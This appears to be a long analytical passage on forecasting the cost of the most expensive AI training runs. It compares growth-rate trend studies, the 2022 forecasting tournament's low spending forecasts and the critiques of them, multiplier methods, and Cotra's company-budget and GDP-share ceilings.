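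Lohn and Musser (2022) used that rate to project costs in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to Cottier's reconstruction, they subtracted 0.08 orders of magnitude a year for cheaper hardware from 1.1 for compute, so costs grew about tenfold a year. They put the most expensive run of 2021 at $450 million, and the projected cost reached roughly the size of the US economy by 2027. They meant this to show that the trend could not continue. They also calculated that, on the same trend, training a single model at the end of 2025 would need every GPU in every data centre for three years.

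Cottier disputed both the starting cost and the growth rate, and was 70 percent confident that the most expensive run of 2021 had cost less than $45 million. But when costs grow tenfold a year, a starting cost ten times lower delays reaching any given level of spending by only one year. The growth rate matters far more, because at Cottier's rate of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, a 100,000-fold increase takes about ten years instead of five.

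That rate came from 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, and it combines two estimates. The first priced compute from the general trend in graphics chips and gave 0.51 OOM a year. The second covered the 48 systems for which Cottier could use the price and speed of the actual Nvidia chips, and gave 0.44. A separate regression on 25 "large-scale" systems since late 2015 gave only 0.2.

In the 2024 paper, Cottier and colleagues instead took every model that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, from October 2015 to the end of 2023. They could estimate amortised costs for 41 of these models, and found that costs grew 2.4 times a year. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* summarises an earlier version of the analysis, which included 45 models and gave the same rate. Cottier and Rahman (2024) reported slightly faster growth in *Training compute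 costs are doubling every eight months*, equivalent to 2.8 times a year.

| Study | Sample | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 (compute) | Well-known large runs, 2012–2017 | 11 times | not given |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Projection from OpenAI's trend | about 10 times | not given |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 124 systems, 2009–2022 | 3.1 times | 2.3–3.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 25 large systems, 2015–2022 | 1.6 times | 1.3–2.5 |
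| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | 41 frontier models, 2015–2023 | 2.4 times | 2.0–2.9 |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | 22 of these, without Google's chips | 3.0 times | 2.4–3.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier models since 2020 | 3.5 times | not given |

### Which models count as the largest

If Cottier's two cost trends from 2023 continued to 2030, the average notable system would cost $500 million to train and the average large one $80 million. Cottier pointed out that the cost of large systems could not grow so much more slowly for long, because ordinary systems would end up costing more than large ones.

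Most of the explanation is a few Go programs from DeepMind, which contributed to both the fastest and the slowest growth rates in the table. AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $1.5 million in 2017, which was 3.7 orders of magnitude above the trend line for all systems. No system in the data cost more until Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that cost an estimated $2.1 million in late 2021. A very expensive run near the beginning of a sample flattens the slope. OpenAI's sample from 2018 ended with AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, so the same spending made that slope steeper.

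AlphaGo Zero's training cost is uncertain. An estimate based on cloud prices put it at $35 million, and Cottier thought the true figure was probably at least half of that. If the run cost $17 million, that is about the same as some outside estimates of the cost of PaLM, which Google announced four and a half years later.

The choice of dates has a similar effect. When Cottier used only systems from September 2015 onwards, the growth rate for all systems was 0.44 OOM a year, or 2.8 times. Moving the start to late October 2017, after DeepMind had published the last of the AlphaGo systems, raised it to 0.58 OOM, or 3.8 times. Over a decade, the difference compounds to a factor of 25. The growth rate varied even more in the sample with actual Nvidia prices, from 0.84 OOM a year for the nine systems before September 2015 to 0.35 for the 39 after.

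Cottier and colleagues tested several rules for choosing frontier models. Taking the top 3, 5 or 20 at release instead of the top 10 made little difference. Choosing models by how far they stood above the general compute trend showed slower growth, because this rule left out many of the earlier models. The 2023 study had defined its large systems similarly, so the rate of 0.2 probably results partly from that definition.

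Leaving out models trained on Google's chips raised the estimated growth rate of cost from 2.4 to about 3 times a year. The trend line also fit better, accounting for 77 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost instead of 58 percent. The slower rate may come from bad price data, since Google has never sold these chips. But the exclusion also removes DeepMind's early game-playing systems, which would steepen the line even if every price were correct. A range of 2.4 to 3 times a year is a fair summary of the evidence up to 2023.

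### From a growth rate to a date

Cottier and colleagues projected the cost of the largest run from GPT-4's $40 million. From its release in March 2023 to the start of 2027 is 3.8 years, so

log10(cost) = 7.60 + 0.38 × 3.8 = 9.04

which is about $1.1 billion. The 90 percent interval for the growth rate, 2.0 to 2.9 times a year, turns this into a range of roughly $560 million to $2.3 billion. That still leaves out the uncertainty in GPT-4's own cost.

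The equation can also be used to estimate when a run will reach a given cost. Cottier asked in 2023 when a single run would cost $233 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP in 2021, a threshold taken from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of advanced AI. The most expensive system in the data was Minerva, at $3.27 million in mid-2022. The base-10 logarithms of the two costs are 11.37 and 6.51, so costs had to rise by 4.86 orders of magnitude (OOM). This would take 9.9 years at 0.49 OOM a year, reaching the threshold in 2032, or 24 years at 0.2 OOM a year, reaching it in 2047.

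Epoch AI's forecasts from 2024 show how quickly differences in growth rate compound. In the Fortune article *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, Meyer (2024) described an Epoch AI projection in which the most expensive run would cost $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, explained that compute was growing by a factor of 4 a year and efficiency by 1.3, so costs roughly tripled each year. Projecting back at that rate from the start of 2030 gives a cost of about $67 million in March 2023, which lies between the amortised and cloud-price estimates for GPT-4. Within months of the article, Cottier and colleagues published a lower growth rate of 2.4 times a year, which would raise that $67 million to only $26 billion by the start of 2030.

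Sevilla called the $140 billion figure "a naive extrapolation", as distinct from a forecast that takes everything into account. Many people who repeat such numbers don't mention this distinction.

### Lowering the rate by judgment

Cottier did not believe either of the dates from Minerva and tried to improve on them, first by combining the two historical rates into one of 0.39 OOM a year. At that rate, a run would cost $200 billion (rounded from the earlier threshold) by 2035. Cottier judged the probability of this to be above 10 percent but no higher than 50 percent, so the best single rate had to be lower than 0.4 OOM a year.

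Cottier lowered the blended rate further for two reasons. Cotra's forecast assumed that spending would double only every two years after 2025, or 0.15 OOM a year, and Lohn and Musser argued that spending could not plausibly approach the size of the whole US economy. Cottier's personal estimate cut the blended rate by a quarter, to about 0.3 OOM a year. A second version gave more weight to Cotra's view and cut the blended rate by half, to 0.2.

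Cottier also raised the starting cost. Extending the historical trend from Minerva put it at about $60 million for the start of 2025, but most of other people's estimates for the same models were higher, so the adjusted forecasts began at $200 million and $380 million.

| Basis of the forecast | Starting cost | OOM per year | Year of a $233 billion run | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend for all systems | $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 0.49 | 2032 | 2031–2036 |
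| Trend for large systems | $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 0.2 | 2047 | 2035–2071 |
| Cottier's own judgment | $200 million in 2025 | 0.3 | 2036 | 2032–2065 |
| More weight on Cotra's view | $380 million in 2025 | 0.2 | 2040 | 2033–2062 |

The intervals extend much further towards later dates than earlier ones because the wait is calculated by dividing by the growth rate. Starting from $380 million, a growth rate of 0.3 gives a wait of about nine years, while a rate of 0.1 gives 28 years.

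Cottier acknowledged that the size of both cuts came from intuition. The procedure is also somewhat circular. Cottier lowered the rate partly because a $200 billion run by 2035 seemed too early, then used the lower rate to calculate when such a run would happen, which more or less guaranteed a date after 2035. The dates of 2036 and 2040 are therefore better read as Cottier's opinion, made consistent with a starting cost, than as a finding from the cost data.

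The adjusted rates were also averages over the whole period until AI transforms the economy. Cottier expected growth to exceed 0.3 OOM a year for some stretch of two to five years, once AI was visibly affecting the economy. Cottier did not intend the rate of 0.2 to be applied to the next three years alone.

### Has growth slowed since GPT-4?

At Epoch AI's headline growth rate of 3.5 times a year, the record cost of a training run would have risen from GPT-4's $40 million to about $2.6 billion by July 2026. In Poleg's chart, the record rose only about tenfold over those 3.3 years, or about 2 times a year.

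The estimated growth rate depends partly on where the comparison ends. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million, and xAI released it 2.3 years after GPT-4, so the cost grew by a factor of 2.9 a year between the two models. The highest known cost then stopped rising, and each month without a new record lowered the average growth rate.

The slope of the trend also depends on the definition of cost. At cloud prices, GPT-4 cost $78 million. Grok 4 cost $490 million under either definition, only about six times GPT-4's cloud-price cost. The gap between the two definitions closed over time, which biases the slope.

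| Comparison with GPT-4 | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 in July 2025, amortised cost | 12 times | 2.9 times |
| Grok 4 in July 2025, cloud-price cost | 6 times | 2.2 times |
| Known record in July 2026, amortised cost | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| Estimated record in late 2026 ($1 billion), cloud-price cost | 13 times | 2.0 times |

Some of the gap between these rates and 3.5 times a year must come from recent models whose cost Epoch AI cannot estimate. However, the $1 billion estimate for late 2026 also implies growth of about 2 times a year, and it does not depend on what developers disclose about each model. Even the top of its range, $2 billion, implies growth of only 2.4 times a year. The estimate assumes that final runs still take about the same share of compute as in 2024, so it could miss a recent shift towards larger runs.

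The headline rate also covers a different period and a different set of models. It starts in 2020, when costs were rising quickly from a low base, and costs tripled each year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Its data may contain little from 2026. Epoch AI says compute among the top five models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5 times a year, that growth takes 5.7 years, so the series would end around autumn 2025, soon after Grok 4. A trend among the top five can also outpace the record for a while, because it can rise as the fourth and fifth models catch up with the first.

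Most of the recorded slowdown is probably real, and a shortage of money does not explain it. Epoch AI reports that compute spending is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI, but the extra compute has gone into experiments and serving customers. A developer could reverse this quickly, because tripling the size of its largest run would take a much smaller share of its budget now than in 2023.

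A growth rate of 2 to 2.4 times a year therefore has better support than 3.5 times for a forecast that starts from the late-2026 record. The higher rate is still useful as the upper end of the range, since training costs for the leading developers as a group grew that fast for most of the decade.

### The objection that the trend must end

OpenAI acknowledged in 2018 that cost would eventually limit the growth of training runs, and two months later *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated when. Carey started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including its experiments. Costs were growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, so they would reach $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, in roughly four years, and $200 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP, in five to six. (A small error in combining the two growth rates makes these dates up to half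 a year too late.) Carey concluded that, unless AI transformed the economy, the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years, with the upper end requiring much cheaper hardware.

Others have repeated the argument with newer numbers. CSET considered it "almost certain" that compute could not keep growing as fast as it had in the previous decade. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned in 2023 that the hardware to train one model could in theory cost more than US GDP by around the mid-2030s. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, puts the limit at about 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a more gradual slowdown, because investors are unlikely to pay for everything at once when the costs are so large and the returns so uncertain.

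The usual reply is that people have been predicting the end of the trend for years and it has continued. Sevilla told Meyer in 2024, "It's still a straight line, and it keeps pointing up." The reply has some merit, because total compute spending has since grown to sums that would have seemed absurd in 2018, and training compute has kept rising.

Carey and CSET criticized a trend in which compute doubled every 3.4 or 3.5 months, which is faster than the trend that has held since. By 2022 Epoch AI, using a larger sample, had estimated a doubling time of six months since the start of deep learning. The critics were right that growth of about tenfold a year would not last, and the trend looks unbroken partly because later researchers estimated slower growth.

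They were less successful at explaining what would end the trend. Around the time Carey's trend line reached $20 billion, the most expensive known run was GPT-4, at $40 million. Growth had fallen behind the old trend while the supposed limit was still hundreds of times higher than actual costs. A spending ceiling gives the latest date at which a trend can end, but developers may slow their spending growth long before then for other reasons.

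Uncertainty about the ceiling also makes the objection less precise, though perhaps not as much as one might expect. If costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, a ceiling ten times higher postpones the end of the trend by less than two years, and if they grow by a factor of 2.4, by 2.6 years. From $1 billion at the end of 2026, costs would reach Cottier's $233 billion in 2031 at the faster rate, in early 2033 at the slower one, and in late 2034 if they only doubled each year.

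Sales of AI chips suggest that the fastest of these rates will be the first to become unsustainable. In Epoch AI's data, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, 1.6 times as much as a year earlier. The cost of a single run can grow faster than the market for a while, as long as developers are willing to divert chips from customers and experiments. They do not seem to have been willing to do this since GPT-4.5 and Grok 4.

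## Multiplying the cost of current projects

A forecaster who distrusts trend lines can instead take the cost of the most expensive known training run, consider what would make the next ones more expensive, and multiply that cost accordingly. This method requires no regression and very little data, which suits forecasters who have many questions to answer.

### From a factor to a growth rate

The cost of a run is roughly the number of chips, times the hours they run, times the price of a chip-hour. A forecaster can therefore calculate the multiplier from the expected change in each. GPT-4.5 used about 63,000 chips for 122 days at about $2.12 per chip-hour, which comes to $390 million. If its successor used three times as many chips for 1.2 times as long, and each chip-hour cost 10 percent less, the multiplier would be 3 × 1.2 × 0.9, or about 3.2, and the new run would cost about $1.3 billion.

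In practice people often pick the whole factor at once, because it feels about right. They may not notice that they have also chosen a growth rate:

annual growth factor = multiplier^(1 / years)

The same multiplier can mean rapid growth or almost none, depending on the date:

| Multiplier | Growth per year over 2 years | Over 6 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 1.12 times | 1.07 times |
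| 3 | 1.73 times | 1.20 times | 1.12 times |
| 10 | 3.16 times | 1.47 times | 1.26 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 2.15 times | 1.58 times |

A tenfold increase in six years amounts to growth of 1.47 times a year, which is below the lowest historical rate in the trend studies, 1.6. If costs grow 2.4 times a year, they increase 191-fold in six years.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-documented use of this method comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The organisers wanted to compare how specialists and generalists judge threats to humanity, and to see whether either group could persuade the other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

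The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) defines superforecasters as people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Hadshar cautions that there is little evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects such as AI. The experts included specialists in AI, but also in biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change.

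Forecasters first worked alone and then in teams, exchanging written arguments and revising their numbers. Each team wrote a rationale summarising its discussion, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones. For forecasts of years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring to avoid waiting for the outcomes. Under this method, Hadshar explains, participants also predicted other forecasters' answers and scored higher the closer they came.

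For question 46, participants forecast the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered gave five percentiles for each date, from the 5th to the 95th. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their median for 2024 was $35 million, with a median 5th percentile of $10 million and a median 95th percentile of $70 million. For 2030, the median was about $100 million and the 95th percentile was only about $250 million.

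Hadshar calculated from the medians for 2024 and 2050 that the superforecasters expected spending to double every 8.4 years. This implies a median of about $300 million for 2050, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate of what Grok 4 cost in 2025. The average also conceals a sharp slowdown after 2030:

| Period | Median at start and end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2030 | $35 million to $100 million | 1.19 times | 4.0 years |
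| 2030 to 2050 | $100 million to $300 million | 1.06 times | 12.6 years |
| 2024 to 2050 | $35 million to $300 million | 1.09 times | 8.4 years |

The experts began from a higher figure, a median of $60 million for 2024, but they also expected slow growth. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the experts' range for annual growth up to 2050 as 5.7 to 19.5 percent, and the superforecasters' as 6.4 to 11 percent. Both ranges are well below the 34 to 91 percent used in Epoch AI's forecasting model of May 2023.

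The superforecasters' spending forecasts look stranger when combined with their forecast that the price of computing power would halve every 4.1 years. If spending grows 8.6-fold between 2024 and 2050 while the computation a dollar buys grows about 80-fold, the largest run of 2050 will use roughly 700 times the compute of the largest run of 2024. By comparison, compute grew about 1,500-fold in the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Combining medians from separate questions is imprecise, but no plausible refinement would close a gap that wide.

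### The reasons for a small multiplier

In a rationale that Hadshar quotes, one team explained why its members disagreed. The lower estimates, including the team's median, were based on present project costs "with a modest multiplier". The higher ones were based on the view of the researcher Ajeya Cotra that costs would climb towards company budgets and megaprojects. Cotra had estimated that the largest run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. Most of the written arguments for a low figure concern the size of the multiplier, and some were stronger than the forecasts they supported.

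Several forecasters believed that costs had stopped rising. One team wrote that costs had stayed around $10 million for years, and that AlphaZero (2017) and PaLM (2022) were in the same range. Another calculated that the largest run of 2021 would have cost $200 million to $1.5 billion if the old trend had continued, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million.

The record cost had been flat for a while because DeepMind's Go programs were exceptionally expensive for their time. But ordinary runs were catching up quickly, and costs across Epoch AI's whole sample had roughly tripled each year up to July 2022, three months before the tournament closed. A flat record is weak evidence that growth has ended, and this also applies to the plateau after Grok 4 that forecasters see in late 2026.

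The comparison with the old trend was also flawed, for a different reason. It showed that costs were no longer growing tenfold a year, the rate implied by OpenAI's 2018 analysis. The same team also cited Carey's calculation that costs would reach $200 billion by about 2023 or 2024 at that rate, which was clearly impossible. But a forecaster can't tell from either point whether costs will grow threefold a year or not at all, and the team seems to have gone straight from rejecting the fastest rate to assuming almost the slowest.

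Another common reason was a shortage of training text. DeepMind's recent research on its Chinchilla model had indicated that developers were making their models too large for the amount of data they used. One team inferred that there would not be enough data to train models with more than about 100 billion weights well, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. One forecaster doubted that the limit would last, since developers could use other data such as video.

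The shortage of human-written text may have affected the number of weights, but it did not hold down spending. xAI still found a record amount of data for Grok 4. Reinforcement learning also uses far more compute than it once did, and the model generates much of the text it learns from during that training. A limited supply of human writing therefore does not limit compute, although a forecaster in 2022 had less reason to expect this.

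The argument from cost-cutting reflected the news of the time. Technology shares had fallen, Meta and Google were cutting costs, and one team suggested that easy money might be over. But $35 million was less than 0.2 percent of $20 billion, Carey's 2018 figure for the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. Even after deep cuts, a company could have funded a far larger run if it wanted one. The caution also didn't last, as the growth of Anthropic's compute bill since 2023 shows.

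Some forecasters doubted that anyone would want a larger run. One team wondered whether researchers had been training large models just to show off, and whether companies would soon decide the spending was unwise. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is evidence against the suspicion that large runs bring in no money, although the company still lost money that quarter.

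Other teams expected cheaper compute and better algorithms to offset the growth in model size. One team thought costs would level off after 2030 and might even fall. This would happen only if developers' demand for compute grew no faster than its price fell. Developers have instead used the savings to train larger models. Figures that Sevilla gave Fortune in 2024 imply that cheaper hardware offset less than a fifth of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale.

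According to one rationale, there was general agreement that no run should last more than a few months, which might limit what a run could cost. The runs for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 probably did last no more than a few months each, but developers can still spend more on a run of the same length by using more chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a 100-day run costs $35 million on about 7,300 chips and $480 million on 100,000.

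The forecast about modular systems was the most perceptive. One team thought total spending on AI training might rise a lot while each experiment stayed small, with developers combining the results into more powerful systems. Another predicted that models would last a long time and improve incrementally. Something like this has happened, since most research compute now goes to experiments and developers often reuse an expensive base model. The argument was a sound reason to expect spending on the largest run to grow more slowly than total spending. It could not justify a figure of $100 million for 2030, because a small share of a budget that grows many times over can still be a large sum.

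The teams had also listed the main reasons to expect growth in spending: strong competition between wealthy companies, the money that would flow in as AI created more value, and the chance of a national or international megaproject. They gave these reasons little weight, so their forecasts were still low.

### The stale anchor

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running. The superforecasters were multiplying an out-of-date starting cost, and their median forecast for the end of 2024 was already below GPT-4's amortised cost of about $40 million.

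The forecast's multiplier for the first two years was not especially low. The forecast rose from the $10 million that one team had in mind in October 2022 to $35 million at the end of 2024, a factor of 3.5 in 26 months, or about 1.8 times a year. Multiplying GPT-4's $40 million by the same factor would have given $140 million, which is still below Stanford HAI's figure of $191 million for Gemini Ultra but much closer than $35 million.

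An outdated starting cost makes every later forecast too low by the same factor, while an error in the growth rate compounds. If the true starting cost is $40 million and the forecaster uses $10 million, every later forecast is too low by a factor of four. The superforecasters' medians imply that spending grows by a factor of 2.9 between 2024 and 2030, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year gives a factor of 191, so their growth rate would make the 2030 forecast too low by a further factor of about 67. In orders of magnitude, the outdated starting cost contributes 0.6 to the error and the slow growth contributes 1.8. The starting cost mattered most for the 2024 forecast, but knowing GPT-4's cost exactly would not have made the 2030 and 2050 forecasts accurate.

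A forecaster can partly correct for an old anchor by bringing it up to date before applying any multiplier:

present cost = last known cost × (annual growth factor)^(age in years)

GPT-3 was about 2.3 years old when the tournament closed. Growth of 2.4 times a year would raise the $4.6 million that one team quoted to $34 million, which is close to GPT-4's amortised cost. The match is partly luck, because $4.6 million is well above the $1.8 million estimate for the amortised cost of GPT-3's final run, and the growth rate comes from research published in 2024. But even a rough correction would have brought the starting cost much closer to the truth than leaving GPT-3's cost unchanged. The correction requires a growth rate, so a forecaster who uses multipliers carefully also relies on the trend.

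Forecasters made the same error on the tournament's question about the price of computing power. In a rationale quoted by Hadshar, one team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article mentioned in the question, and had predicted future prices worse than what chips on the market already offered. The team recognised that this explained most of the disagreement about 2024, which should have been easy to forecast. Deliberation improves a forecast less when several team members rely on the same outdated source.

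### Kokotajlo's criticism

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had reviewed Hadshar's comparison before publication, found the spending forecasts baffling and argued that the participants knew so little about compute spending that readers should substitute more reasonable numbers. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it in compute by his estimate, and many people had then taken GPT-3 as proof that larger models were worth paying for. Yet even the forecasters' high-end figures for a single run a decade later were only a fraction of that compute budget.

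Part of the criticism was based on a misreading. Kokotajlo had assumed a constant doubling time and projected the 95th percentile from $70 million to $140 million in the early 2030s. But Hadshar had inferred that doubling time from the endpoints, and Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that the forecasters had given a separate 95th percentile of $250 million for 2030. Kokotajlo apologised and conceded that his complaint had been somewhat overblown, but maintained that $250 million was still too low and that a median of $100 million was not far above what the largest run had already cost.

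Another commenter argued that the forecasters' numbers were low but not ridiculous, because they had made their predictions in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, before Microsoft's much larger investment, and before outsiders had serious information about GPT-4. The dates are right. The tournament closed on 31 October, ChatGPT appeared on 30 November, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023.

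This defence works well for the 2024 forecast. Nobody could reasonably blame participants for not knowing the cost of an unannounced model, and the question was harder still because it included unreleased models. Hadshar notes that the forecasters' written arguments never mention such models, so they may have missed that part of the question. But secrecy about GPT-4 cannot explain why they expected spending to grow only 1.2 times a year afterwards. By 2022, Epoch AI had estimated that training compute was doubling every six months, and chips were improving far more slowly, so costs had to be rising quickly. The forecasters' rationales did not give strong enough reasons to expect growth to fall from about threefold a year to almost nothing.

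Kokotajlo was therefore right about the longer forecasts, but the defence is fair for the shortest one. The distinction matters because estimates of when advanced AI might arrive are sensitive to the growth rate assumed for later decades.

### When a multiplier works

Multipliers are safest over short periods, because disagreements about growth have little time to compound. If one forecaster expects costs to grow by a factor of 1.2 a year and another expects 3.5, their forecasts differ by a factor of 2.9 after one year, which is smaller than the fourfold range for the starting cost in late 2026. After six years, they differ by a factor of about 600.

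Starting from a recent cost also helps. *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023), on the forecasting website Metaculus, asked almost the same question as the tournament. It opened on 19 June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release. For one of the years it covers, the crowd's median was $128 million, with the middle half of its forecast between $60 million and $214 million, and the result was $178 million. For later years, Metaculus shows medians of $379 million and $873 million. The Metaculus crowd had an advantage in this comparison because its members could revise their forecasts as news arrived, whereas the tournament's participants had to stop in October 2022. Access to newer information is also the reason to start from a recent cost.

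Anyone who picks a multiplier by judgment should first check it against two simple alternatives, a multiplier of one (no change) and the multiplier implied by the past trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions and found that individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The group's median did better than the individuals and may have slightly outperformed no change, but it did not beat the trend. Many of those questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours simple rules, so the result may not carry over fully to training costs. It still suggests that a forecaster needs a specific reason to depart from the trend.

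Construction projects can justify the choice of multiplier. A developer must secure power, put up buildings and order chips before it can start a larger run, so outsiders can often learn about the new capacity in advance. A multiplier based on a half-built cluster is much better grounded than one based on a feeling about the industry. Epoch AI has used clusters under construction for one of its scenarios.

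Even then, the forecaster has to guess how much of the capacity one run will use. GPT-4.5 used about a sixth of the chips that OpenAI's 2024 compute bill could have paid for. If a developer's total capacity triples and the share stays at a sixth, the next run costs three times as much, assuming the same duration and price per chip-hour. If the share drops to a tenth because more chips are serving customers and running experiments, the next run costs only 1.8 times as much. Current construction projects also give little guidance about spending after their completion dates. To forecast spending in 2035, a forecaster has to estimate how much anyone would be willing to pay for a cluster that nobody has planned yet.

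## Working back from company budgets, megaprojects and shares of GDP

Nobody has planned the clusters of 2040, so a forecaster looking that far ahead has no current project to extrapolate from. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, instead asked how much money an organisation could raise for a single training run. Cotra, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). According to Epoch AI, she meant a model whose copies, running in large numbers, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

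Cotra needed a spending forecast for every year from 2025 to 2100, and it strongly affects her results. When Hadshar replaced Cotra's inputs with those of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46 percent to about 20 percent. The slower spending growth they forecast contributed most to the drop.

Carey had also worked with a spending limit but calculated when costs would reach it, whereas Cotra chose the dates and calculated the growth rate.

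### From $1 billion to $100 billion

Cotra's forecast started at $1 billion for the most expensive run of 2025. In 2020 she put the cost of training AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, at about $1 million, and guessed that developers had already spent $2 million to $8 million on models they kept private. If spending started at $2 million in mid-2020 and doubled every six months, it would double nine times by the start of 2025, growing by a factor of 512 to about $1 billion.

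Cotra considered this pace consistent with recent growth in spending and with the resources of companies such as Google. The evidence for that growth included OpenAI's 2018 study, which Epoch AI later judged too aggressive. She also thought that excitement about deep learning would lead several companies to do training runs costing a few hundred million dollars, even if the technology had earned them little revenue. Her conservative forecast for 2025 was $300 million.

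For 2040, Cotra supposed that a company had already paid for a $1 billion run and saw a chance to train a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. The market value of such companies was about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. She doubted that anyone would lend a company much more than its market value for one risky venture, but thought it could borrow 10 to 50 percent of that value. She also expected these companies to grow faster than the economy if AI kept improving, and concluded that one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project by about 2040.

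Besides compute for the final training run, a project has to pay for staff, data and experiments. Cotra estimated that the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as that compute. She thought the ratio was still 10 to 100 in 2020, but that developers would have good reason to lower it once the final run cost billions.

Carrying her ranges through, with no growth in company finances after 2019, gives:

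| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Borrowing | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| Project budget | $150 billion | $600 billion |
| Project cost divided by final-run cost | 10 | 2 |
| Final run | $15 billion | $300 billion |

The geometric midpoint of the last row is $67 billion. Cotra settled on $100 billion, which is modest given her other assumptions, because it requires company finances to grow by only half in twenty years. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research thought her model overconfident because it used fixed values for compute prices and algorithmic efficiency. The same criticism applies to spending, because the model follows a single path even though the top of the range behind her figure is twenty times the bottom.

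A rise from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 is two orders of magnitude in 15 years, so

doubling time = 0.301 × 15 / 2 = 2.26 years

Cotra rounded this to about two years.

### One percent of the largest economy

Costs that doubled every two years from $1 billion in 2025 would exceed US GDP in about 2057, so Cotra also capped her forecast at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, using two American megaprojects as a guide. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years. The Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon, cost about 3.6 percent of one year's GDP over its four peak years.

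These are totals for whole projects, so a limit on one training run has to be lower. Cotra reasoned that transformative AI would be worth more than either project, economically and strategically, so a country might devote 1 percent of its GDP to it for five years, or 5 percent of one year's GDP in total. If the project costs five times as much as its final training run, that run costs 1 percent of one year's GDP.

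| Basis | Whole project, share of one year's GDP | Final run at a ratio of 5 | In dollars, for US GDP in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1.7% | 0.34% | $79 billion |
| Apollo, peak years | 3.6% | 0.72% | $168 billion |
| Cotra's assumption | 5% | 1% | $233 billion |

The two precedents alone support a ceiling of about a third to three-quarters of a percent of GDP, and the rest of Cotra's ceiling depends on her belief that the prize is bigger. Her ratio of 2 to 10 allows a much wider range, from 0.17 percent (Manhattan with a ratio of 10) to 1.8 percent (Apollo with a ratio of 2).

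Once spending reaches the ceiling, it grows only as fast as the economy. Cotra assumed growth of 3 percent a year, close to the US average over recent decades, which doubles spending every 23 years. That rate is reasonable only until transformative AI arrives, the event she was trying to predict. The tournament's organisers defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15 percent in a year. At 15 percent, a fixed share of GDP doubles every five years, and one tournament team forecast "astronomical" spending for this reason.

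### Two years or two and a half

Cotra gives a doubling time of two years in both the text and the accompanying template spreadsheet. Hadshar gives Cotra's figure as 2.5 years. Cotra reviewed the comparison and confirmed that using 2.5 years from 2025 onwards made sense.

The numbers probably differ partly because they come from different spreadsheets. Cotra published the template separately from the sheets with her best-guess, conservative and aggressive forecasts, so their inputs may differ. Hadshar's explanation is that spending doubles every two years until 2040, then more slowly as it approaches the ceiling.

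The arithmetic fits Hadshar's account fairly well. If spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of GDP in 2042, and then almost stops growing, the average doubling time between 2025 and 2047 is about 2.5 years. The average over the whole period to 2100 would be nearly seven years, so the 2.5-year figure can describe only about the first two decades.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Cost of the largest run in 2040 | Year it reaches 1% of US GDP |
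|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.41 times | $181 billion | 2042 |
| 2.26 years | 1.36 times | $100 billion | 2045 |
| 2.5 years | 1.32 times | $64 billion | 2047 |

The exact value lies about halfway between the two that Cotra used. If growth tapers off before spending reaches the ceiling, all three dates move later.

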